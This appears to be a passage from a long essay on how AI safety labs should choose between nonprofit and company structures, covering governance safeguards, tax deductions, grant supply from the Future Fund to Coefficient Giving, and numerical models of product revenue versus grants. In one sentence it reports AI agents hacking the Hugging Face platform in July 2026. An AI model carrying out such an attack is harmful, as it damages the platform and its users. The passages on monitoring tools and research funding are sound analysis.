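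Even a majority might not give a nonprofit control in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft said Altman would lead a new AI team there, and investors considered writing down their shares to nothing. Five days after the dismissal, the board took Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

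Weiss has a model of why well-meaning directors give way to investors. In it, a company's product would do 5 units of good for society, or 15 with an extra safety feature. The company is almost out of money, and its investor will provide no more unless it releases the product now. Directors who care only about society will release it without the feature, because 5 units of good are better than the zero that would result from closing. Society loses 10 units although no director was greedy. If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the directors will let the company close, and society loses the 5 units of good.

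An investor can put the same pressure on directors to close a research team as to drop a safety feature. The directors' best protection is funding from other sources. They can refuse an investor's demand if the lab has two years of cash, or foundations that would keep its researchers employed, but not if it has only two months of cash, whoever sits on the board. Apollo's continuing philanthropic support may therefore protect its research more than its mission seat does.

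Independent directors also know less about the technology than the people building it. Kokotajlo understands the risks from advanced AI well, but would have to rely on Apollo's staff to tell him if Watcher missed a certain kind of deception. Weiss expects this disadvantage to be greatest in young companies with complicated products. He also warns that outsiders who distrust the founders may block something safe.

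Founders who want stronger protection can give a particular person a veto over certain decisions. Delaware law generally allows this in a company's charter or in a contract with shareholders, even for an ordinary corporation. A lab could require a mission director's consent before it closes its research team, sells itself or changes its stated purpose. Courts haven't yet tested how far the newest kind of shareholder contract can go. But a veto over a few named decisions is much easier to enforce than a general duty to balance interests, and it still works when the other directors outvote the mission director.

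Safeguards also have to be in use. Luthien, a small organisation that builds safety tools for coding agents, moved from nonprofit to PBC soon after Apollo, partly because an accelerator it had joined accepts only companies. Its charter provides for a director chosen by an outside guardian, similar to the way a trust helps choose Anthropic's board. According to a preview version of its website, Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. For now, the main protection is that the founders' shares carry seven votes each, which protects the mission only while the founders still care about it.

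Stronger safeguards can make it harder to raise money. An investor who can't force a sale will usually want a lower share price, and unusual documents may put off a fund that considers dozens of companies for each investment. Weiss cites a study that counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, against about 50,000 venture investments in total. This gap is probably mostly because few founders chose the form, rather than because investors refused it. Apollo and Elicit had no trouble raising money as PBCs, but a team that investors are less eager to fund, such as Coordinal's, would have had much less power to insist on a veto.

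Weiss's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't judge whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's structure has worked, because two companies are too few to generalise from. It is still a good reason for a lab to settle veto rights before the first investment, while it can still turn the money down.

### Is a chance of growth worth more than tax-deductible gifts?

An organisation set up as a company can't receive tax-deductible donations. An American in the 37% tax bracket can give a charity $1 of pre-tax income, but can give a company only 63 cents of it. The charity therefore receives 59% more (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59). Manifund acknowledges this advantage but thinks growth can easily outweigh it. It argues that if being a company adds a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large, that chance is worth far more than the deduction.

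On average money, Manifund is right. If the company otherwise stays the same size, its average budget is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

or 90% more than it would have had, compared with 59% more for the charity. But with square-root returns the company's research is worth

0.9 × √1 + 0.1 × √10 = 1.22

while the charity's is worth √1.59, or 1.26. The deduction is then slightly better. The company would need a 12% chance of growing tenfold to match it, whereas 6.5% is enough if research value is proportional to money. Using the power of 0.62 from the global health estimate, the charity is still very slightly ahead.

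Manifund's example is also generous to the company in two ways. First, it assumes that the company loses nothing if it fails. If the company is left with half its original budget in the other 90% of cases, its average budget falls to 1.45 times the original, and the charity has more money even on average. Second, the example is based on the company's size rather than its research. A company that becomes ten times as large may have hired mostly engineers and salespeople. If its research budget has grown only fivefold, its average research budget is 1.4 times the original.

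The 59% overstates the charity's advantage, however, because it applies only to gifts from people who pay the top rate and can deduct the full amount. A foundation's donors have usually already had their tax relief, so its money is worth the same whether it supports a nonprofit or pays a company for charitable work. Suppose a quarter of a lab's money would come from top-rate taxpayers and the rest from foundations that would fund either form. The deduction then adds only about 15%, which is worth 1.07 on the square-root curve, clearly less than the company's 1.22. With those returns and Manifund's odds, the deduction wins only if top-rate taxpayers provide more than about four-fifths of the lab's money. Few labs funded mainly by foundation grants should choose their legal form because of the deduction.

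A lab can also change its structure later. Ought and Apollo both used nonprofit funding to develop their work and brought in investors once they had something to sell. This switch requires time and legal fees, and the company has to pay for what it takes from the nonprofit. But changing from a company to a nonprofit means persuading investors to sell or give up their shares, so a lab unsure whether it has a product keeps more options by starting as a nonprofit.

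## How does the answer change with the supply of grants?

A lab can remain a nonprofit only while somebody funds it. The supply of grants for AI safety has swung sharply since Leahy defended products in April 2022, so a lab could have made the right choice and still regretted it a year later.

### From the FTX boom to dependence on one funder

The Future Fund opened in February 2022, mostly with Bankman-Fried's money. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reports that the fund was particularly interested in projects that could grow to make good use of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to an early version of the wiki entry *Future Fund*, it planned to make investments as well as grants, so a lab could approach it with or without something to sell. Conjecture had wanted an eight-figure sum immediately, which was far too much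 for older funders to give a new team but close to what the Future Fund was looking for.

On 10 November 2022, as FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's staff resigned. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Roughly $32 million of the fund's grants had gone to AI safety, less than a sixth of the $200 million a year that Leahy had said would change his mind. Funding therefore fell far short of his condition even during the boom.

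If a lab was counting on the fund, the grant money it would actually receive (B0) may have dropped from several million dollars a year to nothing within days. A grant that is promised but never paid can leave a lab worse off than a refusal, because the lab may already have hired people or turned investors away.

Grants were harder to find after that, at least for new teams. Apollo launched in May 2023 with $1.4 million less than it needed for its first year, and in 2025 Coordinal applied to four funders and got nothing. Much of the field relied on Open Philanthropy, which had received most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 the foundation changed its name to Coefficient Giving to show that it now worked with many donors. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion that year, an increase of more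 than 50%. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre for philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from donors other than her and her husband. The couple therefore still supplied about four-fifths of the total. That total also covered causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

When one funder dominates a field, a lab that it turns down has few other sources of funding, however much money the funder has left. Favaloro describes Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking as having too few staff and surprisingly few excellent projects to fund, which suggests that the foundation wasn't short of money, though the labs it rejected still were.

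### Large grants in 2026

Some nonprofits can now raise far more from donors than Conjecture raised from investors. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient gave $36 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, the nonprofit that Perez had asked Conjecture to compare itself with. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the attack. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure like this clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

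Governments now fund alignment research too. In February 2026 the British government announced that £27 million was available for the Alignment Project, which its AI Security Institute runs. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* says the money will support about 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Researchers can also get computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists. The project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, would therefore need to consider carefully whether to accept such a grant.

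LawZero, a nonprofit that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, has raised much more. The Canadian and German governments have since given it 300 million Canadian dollars (roughly US$215 million). It is building Scientist AI, a system to monitor and restrain AI agents. Apollo became a company partly to build monitors for AI agents, but LawZero shows that a nonprofit can attempt something similar if its funders give it enough money.

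According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". It has avoided market pressure, but two governments now pay for much of its work. LawZero will use the money for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's AI minister said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A government that pays for national capacity may be less pleased if LawZero's best researchers later want to work elsewhere.

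New nonprofits can also raise substantial funding. Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, two former Google researchers, founded Sampura Research to combine human and AI judgement in a system that detects unsafe behaviour. NDTV Profit reports that they had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. Jain had originally asked Coefficient for a small grant to cover research expenses, and the foundation encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. Coefficient had declined Coordinal's request for $1 million in April of the same year.

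Jain had worked on AlphaFold, the protein-folding project that won a Nobel Prize, and then on DeepMind's safety team, while Coefficient judged that Coordinal's founder had too little research experience. The foundation may have been right about both applications, but the two founders faced very different supplies of grants from the same funder in the same year.

### Where does the figure of $40 billion come from?

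Berger gave Smith a much larger figure for what new AI wealth might add to American philanthropy, about $40 billion a year. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of this each year, they would give away $37 billion. The projection covers every cause they might support, and Berger made clear that it depends on both listings happening and donors spending that quickly.

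Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, but OpenAI has not listed. OpenAI filed its papers confidentially in June. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

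Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's offer price, according to KSL. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares. Some insiders have been able to sell since the first day of trading. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut, though they haven't necessarily given that money to charity.

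Such fortunes may take years to reach a lab. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in a report republished by KSL, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes the technology industry's record with windfalls as mixed.

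Donors can also take their tax deduction long before a charity gets any money. They put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which they can later recommend grants, with no deadline for doing so. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). If a fund pays out a quarter of its balance each year and its investments don't grow, 42% of the original gift remains after three years. A lab that thinks the next three years will be decisive should count only the money it can expect to receive in that time.

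The share that goes to AI safety matters as much as the pace of spending. If the share is 5% and donors spend 10% of Ransohoff's figure for assets each year, AI safety gets an extra $1.85 billion a year, which would raise the field's budget about eightfold from Apart's figure of $250 million. If donors spend only 1.5% a year, it gets an extra $278 million, and the budget roughly doubles. Both would be very good for the field, but they have different implications for a lab deciding whether to take investors' money.

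### How large are these grants for a single lab?

The hypothetical lab's product would have given it an average research budget of $4.8 million a year. Its break-even grant ranged from $1.11 million to $4.8 million, depending on how fast its returns diminished and how much research the product diverted. The table compares those figures with the sums that real organisations received or requested, using an assumed duration for each sum.

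| Funding | Amount per year | Would it beat the invented lab's product? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinal's grant applications, 2025–26 | Nothing | No |
| An average Alignment Project grant, spent in one year | About $600,000 | No, on any of the four curves |
| The minimum Conjecture wanted in 2022, spread over three years | $3.3 million | Yes, unless research value is close to proportional to money |
| Sampura's first $6.5 million, spread over 18 months | $4.3 million | Yes, unless research value is proportional to money and the product diverts less than about 10% |
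| Redwood's $36 million, spread over three years | $12 million | Yes, on every curve |
| LawZero's C$300 million, spread over five years | About US$43 million | Yes, on every curve |

Redwood and LawZero could probably earn more from a product than the invented lab could, so their break-even grants would be higher. For a small new lab, the important gap is between the second and fourth rows. A lab in Sampura's position should usually take the grant. A lab that can get only an average Alignment Project grant should seriously consider products, unless it can combine several grants.

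The Future Fund's collapse could move a lab from near the middle of the table to the top row, where products are clearly the better choice if the lab has one that somebody will back. The large grants of 2026 have moved a few labs to the bottom rows, but they did not help Coordinal.

Few labs know in advance which row applies to them. Suppose a lab with square-root returns has a 50% chance of a $4 million grant and will otherwise get nothing. The grant would yield 2 units of research value a year and the product 1.69, but a 50% chance of the grant is worth only 1. If the lab has to choose between applying and building, it should apply only if it has at least an 85% chance of success.

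A lab that can apply first and build the product if the funder refuses does better than with either plan alone:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.69 = 1.85

This works only if the funder decides quickly. Over five years, about five months of waiting with no research would cancel the advantage. *Don't default to nonprofit* puts the gap between a nonprofit's fundraising rounds at 3 to 12 months. A foundation that answers within a month could therefore keep some labs from turning to products without offering them more money.

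Conditions can also reduce the value of a grant. If half of the $4 million can pay only for work that the lab thinks is useless, the lab has $2 million for useful work. On the square-root curve, $2 million is worth 1.41, so the grant is better than the product only if the product diverts more than about 17% of the research.

### Does an abundance of grants favour nonprofits?

In *Don't default to nonprofit* (July 2026), Carol and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, advised founders to consider starting a company, even though they expected a large influx of money from AI companies. They argued that AI safety has always relied on a small group of trusted grant-makers, whose number can't keep pace if funding grows a hundredfold. A company doesn't have to wait for them, because it can grow by selling things customers like, without a foundation approving each step.

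Ben Stewart, who works at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, replied in a personal capacity. He agreed that founders should consider companies but thought it strange to respond to a surge in philanthropic money by seeking a different kind of capital. If donors have far more to give, foundations will probably make larger and faster grants and support more ambitious growth. Even if grant-making grows far less than a hundredfold, he wrote, the near future may be "the most accessible time in history for founding an ambitious non-profit".

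A hundredfold increase is unlikely. It would raise annual AI safety spending from $250 million to $25 billion, about two-thirds of the total that Ransohoff's estimate implies for all causes. An eightfold increase, to $2 billion, would strain foundations much less.

Stewart also questioned whether venture capital handles large sums more efficiently. He estimated that venture firms invest $4 million to $8 million a year per employee, while Coefficient gives away about $5.9 million per employee, assuming $1 billion a year and a staff of 170. At that rate, foundations would need about 340 people to give away $2 billion a year for AI safety. Hiring that many, twice Coefficient's staff, would be difficult but possible over a few years. Giving away $25 billion a year would take more than 4,200 people. Venture capital firms manage larger sums because they employ 60,000 to 100,000 people in total,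 and a field as small as AI safety can't recruit experts on that scale.

These averages don't account for how hard the decisions are. A venture investor can lose only the money invested and eventually learns whether a company made a profit. Stewart pointed out that a safety funder must consider harm to everyone else, including extreme harm, and has no simple measure of success. A safety grant-maker may therefore need more time per dollar than a venture investor, which supports the worry about capacity in the essay more than it supports Stewart's optimism.

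Chen's best evidence against Stewart was his own experience of raising money. When he sought grants for two Manifund projects, each funder would ask why the other wasn't paying. He called this "funder chicken" and said it had caused weeks or months of delay. By contrast, investors in a popular startup each want to buy shares before the others do. Carol added that foundations may be slow because they fear funding something harmful or flooding the field with poor projects. If so, giving them more money won't make them faster.

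Stewart thought abundant funding would help with at least the first problem. Two foundations argue about which should pay when each wants to save money for something else, but if both have more money than good projects can use, neither loses much by paying. He agreed that Carol's concern was reasonable and said foundations would have to execute well.

Stewart had another argument for nonprofits that would apply even without the new money. A few companies earn most of the profits, and to a lesser extent a few organisations probably do most of the good. Founders who want to reach either extreme usually have to make it their overriding aim, and they can't have two overriding aims. Stewart doesn't particularly care whether a highly profitable company exists if it does little good. He thinks a company that does a lot of good but earns little might as well have been a nonprofit.

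This is a strong objection to a company like Conjecture, which at the time of Verbalize needed both its product and its research to succeed. It is weaker where the product and the research overlap, and Stewart allowed for such exceptions. He also gives too little weight to what owners can do with large profits. Moskovitz's fortune from Facebook later funded Redwood. A company's founders can fund dozens of labs even if the company does no good directly, as long as they give the money away.

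Stewart is more convincing about teams with a strong research record, such as Sampura's. Manifund's advice fits a team that grant-makers can't easily assess but whose product customers can test. There may be few such teams. Coordinal had trouble with grant-makers and also raised only $125,000 from investors, and a team without a record often looks risky to both.

Chen would like foundations to copy more of the startup system. He suggested that they offer large prizes and pay for good work after it has succeeded. New organisations would start as companies and raise money from many smaller investors, who would take the early risk in the hope that a foundation would reward success later. Such a company could do research that no ordinary customer would buy, but its revenue would come from philanthropy and rise and fall with it.

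### Does product revenue arrive when grants don't?

Many founders want product revenue because they fear that grants will become scarce again, but that revenue protects them only if customers keep paying when donors stop giving.

Suppose a lab receives $10 million in grants in a good year and $1 million in a bad one, and each kind of year is equally likely. A product could add $8 million to its research budget, but only in one kind of year. On the square-root curve, money that comes in good years adds

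0.5 × (√18 − √10) = 0.54

units of research value a year on average. Money that comes in bad years adds

0.5 × (√9 − √1) = 1.00

units. Both products bring in $4 million a year on average, but the second is worth nearly twice as much, because it pays for the lab's best work in years when it would otherwise have to stop. A product that sells only in good years would need to bring in about $16.6 million in each of them to be worth as much. If a product sells equally well in both kinds of year, bringing in $8 million half the time regardless of grants, it adds 0.77.

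The lab can get some of this protection without a product. If good and bad years alternate and its funders let it save, it can put aside $4.5 million in each good year and spend $5.5 million every year. This adds 0.26 units, about half as much as the product that sells in good years, and takes no engineers away from research. The savings run out if several bad years come in a row.

Investors' money is likely to arrive when grants are also plentiful. In 2022 Bankman-Fried supplied both. He had invested in Conjecture and, through FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research, had been an early investor in Anthropic. He also financed the Future Fund, which made grants. When FTX collapsed, Conjecture lost the prospect of further investment from him and a possible source of grants in the same week.

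The dependence is less direct in 2026, but it covers much more of the field. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding rises and falls with the price of AI companies. That price can move fast, as it did in Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell below the $83 offer price within days, during a wider sell-off of technology companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a record $122.18 on 3 December.

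The founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the low and about $165 billion eight days later. A week's movement shouldn't affect a foundation that plans to spend over many years. A lasting fall would reduce what donors could give and also make venture investors more reluctant to back AI startups.

Revenue from customers varies more. Gray Swan's largest customers are AI developers, which might cut their spending on outside testing in a crash. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, run an incubator that encourages safety companies to sell to nonprofits. They argue that this is an excellent time to start a company because they expect "vast torrents" of donations from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and because charities can buy services from companies and invest in them. They may be right, but if donors cut back, these companies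 would lose their customers and some of their investors at the same time, so their revenue is close to the 0.54 case.

A hospital that buys transcription or a bank that buys monitoring for its AI agents has less reason to stop when AI shares fall, so a lab with such customers is closer to the 1.00 case. Verbalize could have protected Conjecture in this way if it had sold well, but it had nothing to do with alignment. The customers who most want serious safety work are often AI developers and the nonprofits that study them, and they are also the most exposed to a crash. Monitoring for banks' AI agents may be one of the few products that offer both some direct safety benefit and some protection from a crash.

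Other donors can also protect a lab. LawZero's government funding doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price, although an election could end it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to become more important. If the lab in the example can raise $3 million from a government in each bad year, this adds 0.50 units. That is half what the product that sells in bad years would add, but the lab doesn't have to build anything. Governments are slow, though, and a lab that has never applied to one can't count on getting money from it in the middle of a crisis.

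### Why can it pay to wait?

A shortage of grants may last a year or two, but investors who buy shares during the shortage still own them afterwards. The lab will also still have customers under contract and the staff it hired to serve them.

Corporate structures are hard to change, even for rich companies. Weiss recounts that when OpenAI announced in late 2024 that it would replace its capped-profit structure, critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan only in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to give its investors more, whereas a lab returning to grants would have to ask its investors to accept less.

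This makes waiting valuable. Suppose a lab with square-root returns can get only $1 million a year in grants today. There is a 50% chance that in a year the grant on offer will rise to $5 million a year and stay there. Otherwise it will remain at $1 million. The lab can build the invented product now or in a year, but once it has investors it can't go back. It cares about the next five years.

If the lab builds the product immediately, it achieves 1.69 units a year, or 8.47 in total. If it relies on grants whatever happens, it achieves 7.47 on average. A third plan is to live on the small grant for a year and then choose:

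1 + 0.5 × (4 × √5) + 0.5 × (4 × 1.69) = 8.86

Waiting is the best of the three options, even though the product is worth much more than today's grant. The lab gives up some research in the first year, but it avoids being tied to a product just before a large grant becomes available. Waiting remains the better plan as long as the chance of the larger grant is above about 32%.

The answer changes if the lab could leave the product business without penalty. It could then sell the product for a year, switch to grants if they improved, and achieve 9.55 units. Being able to reverse the decision adds about 1.1 units, more than half a year of research at the product's average. A lab that can earn enough from fees and client work therefore has reason to prefer them to venture capital during a grant shortage. The owners of a consultancy like AE Studio, for example, can turn away clients when a good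 grant arrives.

Waiting also carries risks, since a rival may take the lab's best customers or investors may lose interest. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the delay reduces the product's value by more than about 11%. It comes out ahead only if at least four years of useful research remain. With only three, the lab should build the product at once, because it would have too little time to recover what it lost by waiting in the first year.

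Conjecture's founders expected AGI soon, which gave them a good reason not to spend 2022 waiting for foundations to change. Most of what they would have learned by waiting would have been bad news. A lab that turned investors away that summer because the Future Fund had promised it a grant would have had to start looking for them again in November, when the fund collapsed.

A lab making this choice in December 2026 could learn more than usual over the next twelve months. Many Anthropic employees will be free to sell or give away most of their shares in the spring, and OpenAI expects to list during the year. By the end of 2027, the lab should know better whether the new donors give quickly and whether they support teams like its own. Until then, a lab with enough money for a year could apply for grants and try out a product on a few customers, then wait for the results of both before selling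 any of its own shares.
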